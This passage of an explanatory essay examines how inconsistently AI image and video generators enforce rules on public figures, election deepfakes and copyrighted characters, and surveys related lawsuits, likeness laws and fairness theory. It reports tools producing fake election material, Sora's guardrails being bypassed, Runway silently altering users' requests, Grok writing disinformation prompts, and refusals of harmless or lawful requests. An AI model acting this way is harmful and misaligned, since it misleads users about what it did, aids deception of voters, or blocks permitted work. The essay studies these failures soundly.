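OpenAI and Stability AI blocked prompts almost independently of each other. If OpenAI had blocked a prompt, the chance that Stability AI had also blocked it that week was about 17%, compared with 14.8% for all prompts. Both companies blocked the same prompt in the same week about 208 times, and chance alone would have produced about 181. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this, because it also counts prompts that both companies allowed. OpenAI agreed with StarryAI, which blocked nothing, 83% of the time, more often than it agreed with Stability AI.

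These results describe three services in 2024. They are based on US politicians and on prompts written by a language model, which real users might have worded differently.

### From a ban to an opt-out

In 2024, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT prohibited pictures of political figures (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of people on the presidential tickets in the month before the election. Other companies had strict rules but enforced them poorly. Midjourney, for example, forbade pictures for political campaigns or for influencing an election, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, got election disinformation from it in 65% of test runs.

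OpenAI dropped this ban in March 2025 as part of its move away from blanket refusals. Public figures who did not want to appear in its generated images had to fill out a form, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

This changed what a user could learn from a refusal. A refusal to draw one senator is a good guide to whether a request for another will be refused if the rule bans all political figures, but not if it lets individuals opt out, because the user does not know who has objected. The same problem arises with copyrighted characters.

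By October 2025, the major services differed widely in which real people they would depict. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, allowed all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates.

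Google's Gemini was among the most restrictive tools in the Tow Center's testing until Google released a new image generator that month. Gemini then made realistic pictures of Swift, Biden, Trump, Musk and the New York politician Andrew Cuomo. Meta refused Swift but allowed everyone else on the list, so a user who had tried only Swift would have thought Meta stricter than Google. Google's Nano Banana model still refused about a third of the longer descriptions of celebrities in Sony AI's tests the following March.

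The Tow Center's test is useful, but it covered only one kind of scene, and CJR does not report any repeat trials. ChatGPT might have made a different selection on a second try. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, a mayoral candidate, but the pictures did not look like him, perhaps because the models had too few training pictures of him.

### Sora's rules for the living and the dead

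OpenAI's video app Sora had stricter rules for real people than ChatGPT. Users could record a "cameo" of themselves and let others put their likeness into videos. When the Tow Center tested it, Sora produced video of a real person only when the request tagged that person's cameo, such as that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI said the rules were stricter than ChatGPT's because highly realistic video and audio raise serious concerns about likeness and deception.

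Enforcement was less complete than the Tow Center's result suggests. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated media, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release. Sora also produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

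A test of fifteen people can easily miss failures like this. If the guardrail had failed for 5% of public figures, a random sample of fifteen would have had a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of including none of them.

The opt-in rule applied to living people, and users could at first make videos of historical figures without permission. Some made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October 2025 OpenAI paused all videos of King at his estate's request. OpenAI acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. It also allowed representatives of other dead public figures to opt out.

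Under these rules, Sora could correctly refuse to make videos of a living actor who had not opted in and a dead civil rights leader whose estate had objected, but still make one of another dead leader whose estate had not objected.

Some refusals don't fit rules meant to protect elections or the estates of dead people. Microsoft's Bing image generator once blocked requests for Julius Caesar. The cause may have been a crude filter for the names of political leaders, or a violence filter that associated Caesar's name with assassination. Users could not tell from the block which it was, or whether Augustus would be blocked too.

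### Fake election pictures in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. Most of its published examples are invented election scenes and documents rather than pictures of named politicians. But Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the tools often added convincing details nobody had asked for, including government seals and real officials. A filter that looks for names in the request cannot prevent this, because the request doesn't name the officials.

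The chatbots were much more reliable with claims in text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under repeated questioning. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced convincing material.

The October tests showed changes in both directions.

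| Tool | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, slower mode | Would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional | Refused the memo |
| ChatGPT, fast mode | Removed the label on request | Drew a cartoon version of the memo |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Added no visible watermark |

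In the first tests, ChatGPT's slower mode refused to remove the label from the memo and its fast mode removed it, so the effect of OpenAI's policy depended on the mode. Ahmed reports that OpenAI has since closed this gap. In October, one mode refused and the other drew a cartoon, but neither produced a realistic fake. ChatGPT also now consistently answered the prompts about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI is presumably the only company where Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement.

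The change at Meta AI is harder to interpret because it may reflect a looser rule, a new model or chance. If a tool refuses a request half the time, a test in April and another in October will show a refusal followed by a fake 25% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Gemini's visible watermark affects whether viewers can recognise a fake, rather than whether the user can make one. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that an invisible watermark remained and that the other tools changed little.

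Some tools changed what users asked for without telling them. When the researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it created the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. Ahmed regards such partial refusals as weak, because another company's tool could be used to reverse the change, and suggests that an open refusal may sometimes be better. A determined user could still try another tool after an open refusal, but an honest user would at least know that a rule had blocked the request.

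A chatbot's own explanation can be an unreliable guide to its rules. Researchers asked several chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok complied, and in early runs it said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs it left out this remark but still wrote the prompts, so a user who took the omission as a sign of a new rule would have been wrong.

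A few days after Ahmed's article, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a far less favourable result for OpenAI in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures that spread false claims about midterm election candidates 80% of the time.

The two results may not conflict. The Brennan Center's examples mainly concern fake evidence about how elections are run, while NewsGuard tested false claims about individual candidates. OpenAI may protect the voting process more than candidates' reputations, which would fit its 2025 decision to stop treating public figures as off-limits. But the tests may also have used different versions or modes of the product, and nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same version and mode.

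In an earlier test with 20 prompts based on false news stories, NewsGuard got misleading pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E for 2 prompts, from Midjourney for 9 and from Grok for 16. OpenAI's rate rose from 10% in that test to 80% in the later one, the same as Grok's earlier rate. The two tests covered different subjects, so the rise doesn't measure how far OpenAI's guardrails have loosened. Still, it is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts in the earlier test.

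### Which differences could a policy justify?

A provider could easily defend a stricter rule for the weeks around an election, when there is little time to correct a false picture of a candidate. Stability AI's blocking in 2024 looks like such a rule, since it applied mainly to the candidates, hardly depended on wording and ended soon after the vote. But users could not have learned about it from the policy. A developer who tested the service in mid-October would have concluded that it allowed pictures of candidates, and would have been wrong a week later.

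What a picture shows can also justify different decisions about the same person. For example, most policies distinguish between a picture of Harris giving a speech and one of her staging a coup. OpenAI blocked prompts about Biden at a higher rate, but those prompts came from different headlines and described different events, so the data from Greene and colleagues cannot show whether OpenAI favoured particular politicians. Testing that would require requests that differ only in the politician's name.

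Consent is a good reason to treat people differently, but an image generator usually cannot check it, just as it usually cannot check a licence. In October 2025, Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released an advertisement with AI-generated scenes of him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. A policy could sensibly allow Cuomo to make those scenes and forbid a rival from making similar ones of him, but the two prompts might be identical. Sora's cameos solved this problem for people who had registered, but Sora refused harmless requests about everyone else.

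Satire complicates matters further. In the same week as Cuomo's advertisement, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted AI-generated videos of a cartoonish Vance. Vance had presumably not consented, but few viewers would have taken the videos for real. OpenAI's later use of cartoons for election prompts follows similar reasoning, since a cartoon can keep the user's idea and is much less likely to deceive. A cartoon can still ridicule someone, though, so a provider that wants to prevent humiliation as well as deception needs another rule.

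Differences between products can be reasonable too. Realistic video with a matching voice may deceive more people than a still picture, and laws on the use of a person's likeness vary from place to place. It is much harder to see why a fake government memo should be acceptable from a fast model but not from a slow one.

No obvious rule explains why OpenAI in 2024 would block a request for a photograph of a politician one week and respond with a picture of an unnamed stranger the next. The difference hardly mattered for preventing deepfakes, because both responses usually avoided showing the real politician. But users learned that their request had broken a rule only when it was blocked.

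## What legal consequences can uneven enforcement have?

Very few laws require an AI provider to treat similar requests alike, but uneven enforcement still creates legal risk. Each prohibited image that gets through may violate someone's rights, and the requests the provider blocked can be evidence that it could have blocked more.

The legal risk depends on which right is involved. Copyright protects original works, including distinctive characters, against copying, even if nobody is misled. Trademark law protects names and logos that identify a product's source, so infringement usually depends on whether a use would confuse buyers. The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice, and in the United States it comes mostly from state law. A provider can therefore justify blocking superheroes more often than logos, as the strictest services in Sony AI's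 tests did. But logos still carry some risk. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found limited trademark infringement because early versions of Stable Diffusion had put Getty's watermarks on some pictures.

### What does partial blocking prove?

Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed in a federal court in Los Angeles, points out that Midjourney already blocked prompts for violence or nudity. The studios argue that it could have blocked their characters too, as competitors did, and chose not to.

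The comparison with nudity is weak, because a filter can detect nudity in a picture but not a missing licence. Even the existing filter made mistakes, since Midjourney warned users in its error message that "our AI moderation might have gotten confused". Competitors' filters are better evidence that blocking characters is feasible, but Sony AI's tests showed that they are far from complete.

Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025), filed that September, gives a stronger example. When Midjourney launched video generation, it at first refused to animate many pictures of Warner Bros. Discovery's characters, even though its own image generator had made them. In August it removed this block and told subscribers to expect "fewer blocked jobs". Disney and Universal say in their *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* with Midjourney (2025), a planning document for the court, that the block lasted about two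 months.

If these allegations are true, Midjourney could recognise at least some characters and stop at least some videos, but the allegations don't show how accurately it did so. The filter could have been accurate, or it could have been crude, missing many famous characters and blocking many original ones. If it was crude, Midjourney might have removed it to reduce mistaken blocks, which would also explain the announcement.

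Warner Bros. Discovery argues that Midjourney could block the videos only because it knew the pictures infringed copyright. That doesn't follow, because a company may block pictures it believes are lawful just to avoid a lawsuit. It is harder for Midjourney to explain why it lifted the block, since Disney and Universal had already sued by then.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 could limit how the studios use the video block. Plaintiffs cannot use a precaution taken after a harm to prove the defendant's fault, but they may use it to prove that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging people from fixing problems. It is unclear how a court would apply it to a precaution that the defendant introduced for a new product and then withdrew.

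In its answer to the first complaint, Midjourney (2025) admits that it limits violence and nudity. But it says it cannot know whether a picture infringes copyright without notice from the owner and information about how someone is using it, since users may be making fan art, trying out ideas or commenting on popular culture. Midjourney also argues that the studios should have used its takedown procedure, which requires the web addresses of specific pictures.

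This argument is good for a single ambiguous picture but less convincing for characters that the studios had already named in letters to Midjourney, such as Shrek and R2-D2. Midjourney could look for those characters without knowing what each user planned to do with the result. A takedown procedure also does little about pictures that users download privately, because the copyright owner never sees them.

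### Direct and secondary liability

The legal importance of a company's ability to block output depends on who a court decides made the copy. Direct liability falls on the person or company that made, displayed or distributed the copy. Secondary liability holds a company responsible for someone else's infringement. Disney and Universal claim that Midjourney is directly liable. They argue in the alternative that it is secondarily liable if the court decides that its subscribers made the copies.

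| Issue | What the copyright owner must show | How uneven blocking could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The provider itself copied, displayed or distributed the work | Having refused other requests is no defence |
| Vicarious infringement | The provider could supervise a user's infringement and profited directly from it | Working filters are evidence of control |
| Contributory infringement | The provider intended its service to be used for infringement | Gaps alone prove little, but advertising them could suggest intent |
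| Wilfulness, which raises damages | The provider knew that it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk | Removing a filter after complaints may count against the provider |

Midjourney argues that it is not directly liable because its users, not the company, cause each picture to exist. Federal courts in California require "volitional conduct" for direct liability, meaning the defendant must have caused the copying more directly than by running an automatic system. For example, the owner of a photocopier is not usually liable for what customers copy on it.

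An AI generator differs from a photocopier because the user doesn't supply the original. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that a generic request for a battle between comic-book superheroes produced Superman, Batman and the Flash, none of whom the user had asked for. The case for blaming the user is stronger when the prompt names the character, but even then the model supplies the details of the costume and face.

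If the provider is directly liable, a high refusal rate gives little protection. If a system refuses 99% of requests for a particular song lyric and 10,000 people ask, about 100 of them still get a copy. Larsen's results for copyrighted text suggest such gaps are likely.

However, an owner who chooses statutory damages under the US Copyright Act receives an amount for each work infringed, not for each copy. The maximum is usually $30,000 per work, but $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100 works, a finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum from $3 million to $15 million. The video block could therefore be expensive for Midjourney if it helps to prove wilfulness, even if it doesn't help to prove infringement.

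The studios also want an injunction that would stop Midjourney from offering its service without "appropriate copyright protection measures". If they get one, the consistency of enforcement will itself become a legal question. Federal injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what they forbid, so the judge would have to decide whether failing to block one copyrighted character breaches the order or whether a well-run filter is enough to comply.

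### How *Cox v. Sony* changed the argument

In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), the US Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove. Sony Music and other companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music, and had won a $1 billion jury verdict. The Court ruled that knowingly serving infringers is not enough. The provider must have intended infringement, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use.

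The second condition recalls the Court's 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes how Disney and Universal tried and failed to hold Sony responsible for what viewers recorded.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. OpenAI had already used the same strategy successfully, according to *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Midjourney argues there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material.

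The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They can point to Midjourney's public Explore page, where visitors could search for characters such as Yoda and see the pictures and the prompts that produced them. They could also cite Midjourney's promise of "fewer blocked jobs", although the company may have meant mistaken blocks of any kind.

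Another court has allowed a contributory claim against an AI company after *Cox*. The plaintiffs allege that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts that located and downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the claim survived because of those scripts, not the toolkit as a whole. By analogy, a general image generator whose filter misses some requests would be hard to describe as tailored to infringement, but a special mode for making famous characters might qualify.

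*Cox* therefore weakens the argument that a provider is liable simply because it could have blocked more. The argument still matters for vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit and which the Supreme Court did not decide in *Cox*. The studios object that Midjourney's motion does not address their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Under vicarious liability, a provider with working filters may look worse than one with none, because the filters demonstrate control. But a provider can't avoid liability simply by doing nothing, since it may have the right and ability to control its service even if it doesn't use them.

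### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court took a much stricter view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple questions. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for these outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the model, and the prompts had not dictated the wording of the answers.

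The court also ruled that the memorised lyrics inside the model were copies. On that reasoning, a perfect output filter would prevent further infringement in answers, but the model itself would still infringe. The ruling was open to appeal and does not bind courts in other countries. The result might also be different if a user works hard to extract a text, because the court relied on the simplicity of the prompts.

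Because the German approach and *Cox* give providers different incentives, a provider that follows both may have reason to refuse to quote a lyric in Munich but quote it in Los Angeles. A user who compared the two responses might see only inconsistency.

### The missing prompts in the Midjourney case

The studios' complaints include many pictures of their characters but not the number of attempts it took to get them. Midjourney wants all the prompts the studios used in preparing the complaints, including those whose results the studios left out.

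In June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin refused to order the studios to disclose the unused prompts (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). According to an extract in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026), the dispute did not focus on the prompts behind the disputed pictures or the other pictures that Midjourney made from those prompts at the same time. Richlin did order the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI. He found Midjourney's broader requests either irrelevant or protected as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit (Atkins, 2026, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*).

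The strength of the pictures as evidence could depend on how many other prompts the studios tried. If the studios got 50 infringing pictures from 60 prompts, almost any subscriber could get such pictures at will. If they needed 5,000 prompts, Midjourney could argue that infringement was rare or that its guardrails already blocked most of it.

The extra pictures from successful prompts do not solve this problem, because they come from a biased sample. Suppose that each prompt produces four pictures and that each picture independently has a 10% chance of infringing copyright. The chance that a prompt produces at least one infringing picture is

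1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%

If the studios disclose only those prompts, about 29% of the resulting pictures (0.10/0.344) are infringing. This selection alone makes the service look almost three times as likely to infringe as it is.

The studios reasonably answer that a picture can infringe copyright no matter how many attempts preceded it. The failure rate matters more for other questions, such as whether Midjourney acted wilfully and how much its service harms the market for the originals. Courts have not agreed on this. *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* notes that the magistrate judge in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers, found such statistics relevant. One compromise would be to disclose only the number of prompts, refusals and recognisable characters, which would show the rate without revealing most of the lawyers' thinking.

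Disclosing the unused prompts might also hurt Midjourney. If the studios left out hundreds of pictures only because they already had enough examples, the full set would show that infringement was easy.

Even a complete list would describe what investigators got when they were looking for infringement, not what ordinary subscribers get. Midjourney's records could show the latter, but ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* warns that there are too many prompts and outputs to collect or review in full. A random sample would be enough for an estimate. If reviewers found the studios' characters in 50 of 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, the estimated share would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. That would mean about 3.6 to 6.4 million pictures per billion, and Midjourney's users have made more than a billion. Such an estimate would support both Midjourney's argument that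 the vast majority of pictures had nothing to do with the studios and the studios' argument that there were millions of copies.

Midjourney asked the district judge, John A. Kronstadt, to review Richlin's ruling. According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), much of the request concerns the studios' own AI projects, which Midjourney hopes will show that the industry regards training on other people's work as fair use. The studios' lead lawyer has called the company's demands a "fishing expedition". *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (Daily Journal) reports that, at a hearing, Kronstadt questioned the limits on evidence about the studios' AI development.

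The two sides were still gathering evidence in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Richlin approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a full copy of the data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The court had not ruled on the motion about contributory infringement by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The training data include captions, which may show how easily Midjourney could have found and removed pictures of named characters. That would be more direct evidence of what it could have prevented than its treatment of nudity.

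### Laws on the use of a person's likeness

Most likeness laws apply to people who publish a fake or companies that host one. Few apply to a general-purpose generator just because it sometimes makes a picture its own policy forbids.

| Law | Status | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Unauthorised use of a person's name, image or voice | People who knowingly publish it, and suppliers of tools made primarily to produce unauthorised likenesses |
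| California's AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Digital replicas of dead personalities in films, videos and recordings | Anyone who produces, distributes or makes them available without consent |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Criminal rules since May 2025, platform duties since May 2026 | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | People who publish them, and platforms that host users' content |
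| NO FAKES Act (US) | A bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Unauthorised digital replicas of anyone's voice or appearance | Publishers, hosts and suppliers of tools designed mainly to make them |
| Denmark's copyright reform | Proposed by the government in 2025 | Realistic digital imitations of any person | People who share them publicly without consent |

The ELVIS Act is the best known because Tennessee wrote it with AI voice clones in mind. Its rule for tools depends on their "primary purpose or function", so it would probably cover an app sold for cloning singers' voices. It probably wouldn't cover a general image generator that usually refuses requests for celebrities, even if the generator often failed to refuse them. The NO FAKES Act takes a similar approach to tools, but the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

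The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties apply to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. They could therefore cover a social video app with its own generator, but might not cover a generator that returns pictures only to the person who asked for them. The Act does not cover most political deepfakes or require platforms to prevent intimate images from being generated.

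California's law on dead personalities comes closer to covering generation because it applies to anyone who "produces" a replica. Whether the user or the provider produces the result is also a question in the Midjourney case. If courts decide that the provider does, a service that blocks one dead performer but fails to block another could owe the second performer's heirs at least $10,000 for the replica, but nothing for the inconsistency itself.

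Denmark's proposal would protect ordinary people as well as performers, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. It targets publicly shared imitations, so private generation would be largely unaffected. A provider could apply the strictest of these standards worldwide, but it would refuse much that is lawful elsewhere. If it follows each local law, users in different places will see different boundaries.

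### Does any law require consistency?

A 2021 Florida law required large social media platforms to apply their standards for removing content and banning users "in a consistent manner", but federal courts blocked that provision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but said that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which content to carry. A similar law for AI generators would probably face the same First Amendment objection, although courts might treat generated content differently from a selection of other people's posts.

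Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to explain their content restrictions, including any automated decision-making, and to enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". The preamble adds that enforcement should not be arbitrary or discriminatory. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users specific reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and to disclose whether they used automated means.

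If these duties applied to every refusal by an AI system, some common practices would be hard to defend, such as returning a generic error code instead of a specific reason. A service that blocked one wording of a harmless request and allowed another might also struggle to show that it was objective. But Article 14 sets a standard of care and does not require identical results, so a provider could probably defend occasional errors by showing that it tests and corrects its filters.

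It is disputed whether the duties apply to AI generators. The Act covers intermediaries that transmit or store information provided by users. One argument for applying it is that a prompt or an uploaded picture is information from a user, and that many services store conversations and let users share the results. The opposing argument is that the provider creates the answer, so it is not an intermediary for that answer. A refusal before generation also removes nothing the user had posted.

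The Act may apply differently to different parts of one product. A public feed of users' generated videos looks like an ordinary hosting service, and the European Commission has already used the Act to investigate X over the use of its Grok chatbot on the platform. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, in which case Article 14 would apply but Article 17, which covers only hosting, would not. If a service does count as a host, Article 17 applies much more clearly to suspending an account for repeated violations, as Runway does automatically, than to refusing a single prompt.

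Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and give rights holders a way to complain. The code is voluntary, and signing it does not protect a company from copyright claims. The code requires companies to try to prevent infringement but not to treat requests equally, so a provider could comply while protecting famous films better than an unknown illustrator's work.

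Consumer law can turn a policy into an obligation if the provider presents it as a promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A company that advertised a generator as never depicting real people would risk such action if the generator regularly did. However, a rule forbidding users to depict real people creates a duty for users and does not guarantee that the software will stop them. Most content policies contain many rules of this kind.

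Courts have sometimes treated moderation rules as promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue a contract claim that Facebook had failed to act against fraudulent advertisements as its terms promised. The court held only that the law protecting platforms from liability for other people's content did not block a claim based on the platform's own commitment. It did not decide whether Meta had broken that commitment. An AI provider can reduce this risk by promising less, but users then learn less from its policy.

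Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a trader may alter a continuing digital service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer, the consumer can usually end the contract. A subscriber whose image generator began refusing a whole category of lawful pictures might therefore have a claim, but one who got different decisions on two similar prompts would find it much harder to show that the service had changed. EU law may also treat a provider as misleading consumers if it breaks a publicised commitment to a code of conduct, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, and a commitment to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards is hard to verify.

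### Lawful uses that strict blocking would suppress

Blocking every picture that might contain a protected character is the simplest way to avoid missing one, but it would also block parody, criticism and news illustration. US courts judge fair use by the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the market, and an image filter has little of this information. For example, two users could receive the same picture of Darth Vader, one for a satirical article and the other for an unlicensed T-shirt.

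Even a filter that wrongly blocked only 0.1% of lawful pictures would block a million out of every billion. The error rate would probably be higher for parodies than for landscapes, because a parody usually has to resemble its target.

Providers also have a financial reason to err on the side of blocking. Suppose that a company earns 10 cents from each picture and that an infringing picture costs it $10 on average in legal risk. Delivering the picture is worthwhile only if

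0.10 > q × 10

where q is the chance that it infringes copyright. The company should therefore refuse whenever q is above 1%, even though a request with a q of 2% is 98% likely to be lawful. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is real, because a copyright owner can sue for a missed character while a frustrated parodist usually cannot sue for a refusal. Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim, and it doesn't oblige a private company to make the parody. The First Amendment restricts the government, not Midjourney.

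Midjourney may not be able to defend itself by pointing to its users' lawful purposes. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a commercial copy shop could not rely on its student customers' educational purpose when it sold them copied course materials. If Midjourney is the one making the copies, a court could similarly judge the company's commercial purpose instead of a subscriber's wish to make fan art. The studios would then have a stronger case for blocking pictures that the subscriber might be legally allowed to draw by hand.

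Likeness laws generally allow commentary. The ELVIS Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, and California's law on dead personalities has similar exceptions. A provider that blocks every picture of a real person prevents its users from relying on these exceptions. It may have a sound reason, because it often cannot tell satire from deception, but these laws do not require such a broad block.

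EU law more explicitly protects lawful uses on large platforms where users share content. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires these platforms to make best efforts to keep infringing works off their services without preventing lawful uses such as quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the article partly because of this limit. It said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The directive was written for uploads and doesn't clearly cover a refusal to generate a picture, so a European parodist may have a right to keep a drawing on a video platform but not to have an AI system draw it.

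## When is uneven enforcement unfair?

Uneven enforcement can be unfair even where it is legal. People may object that a decision was random, that the system treats some group worse than others, or that nobody told them the rule or the reason. These complaints need different evidence and remedies. For example, a provider can publish a rule that discriminates, or make random mistakes that affect all groups equally.

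### Treating like cases alike

The objection to randomness rests on an old principle, that like cases deserve like treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition, now usually called individual fairness. They had decisions about people in mind, such as which credit card to offer someone, but the condition works equally well for requests:

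D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two cases, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they are completely different. M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision on x, and D measures how far apart M(x) and M(y) are. If the only decisions are to refuse or fulfil, D can be the difference between the two refusal probabilities. If two requests are 0.1 apart and the system refuses one 90% of the time, it must refuse the other at least 80% of the time.

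The condition compares probabilities, so randomness alone doesn't violate it. A system that decided every request by a fair coin toss would satisfy it. A filter that always makes the same decision on the same request can violate it badly, because two requests with almost the same score may fall on opposite sides of its threshold. A filter that refused gradually more often as the score rose would be fairer by this measure, but its decisions would be harder to predict.

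### Who decides which requests are alike?

The condition can't be applied until someone defines the distance. For example, a user might ask for a joke in which a wealthy person mocks a poor person, or for the same joke with the roles reversed. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs with 80 request templates and 33 identities. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when the wealthy person did the mocking, a difference of 54 templates out of 80. The gap was 58.8 points for GPT-4o, 27.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 for Grok 4.

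Whether Claude's gap of 0.675 is unfair depends on the policy. If the direction of a joke is irrelevant under the policy, the distance is 0 and the gap is plainly unfair. If the policy is stricter about ridiculing people with less power, the distance might be 0.8, and the gap is acceptable.

Kim and colleagues take the first view, and object that the models penalise the speaker's identity rather than the content of the request. A provider could answer that jokes about poor people do more harm than jokes about rich people, but it would then have to rank groups, which soon becomes awkward. Four of the models refused, on average, 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse. For a software engineer's joke about a janitor, the figures were 52% and 22%. To defend these gaps, a provider would have to say that it meant to protect Chinese people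 from Americans' jokes and janitors from software engineers' jokes.

Dwork and colleagues did not trust companies to define similarity themselves. They wanted the definition to be public and open to challenge, and expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. AI providers mostly write their own policies, decide which differences matter and handle enforcement themselves.

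### Equally accurate filters that disagree

A filter can give the same answer every time and still be arbitrary if a slightly different training run would have produced a different answer. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxic-text classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best publicly available one. Those versions failed to agree unanimously on 34.2% of the test texts. For a second model, with 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%.

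Gomez and colleagues' comparison to a judge who tosses a coin in a third of all cases overstates the problem, because the share of texts with any disagreement rises with the number of versions compared. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on only 8.3% of texts. Within the disputed third, that corresponds to a typical split of about 86% to 14%, far from the even split of a coin toss. Several of the test collections were also designed to be difficult, and in three of the four, the best public model labelled only 58% to 68% of the texts correctly. Ordinary posts would probably produce fewer conflicts.

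Still, this kind of arbitrariness is hard to discover, because somebody has to train several versions and compare them. Resending a request doesn't reveal it, since the deployed version always gives the same answer. Ambiguous texts explain only some of the disagreements between versions, because the versions also disagreed about texts that all the human labellers had judged alike.

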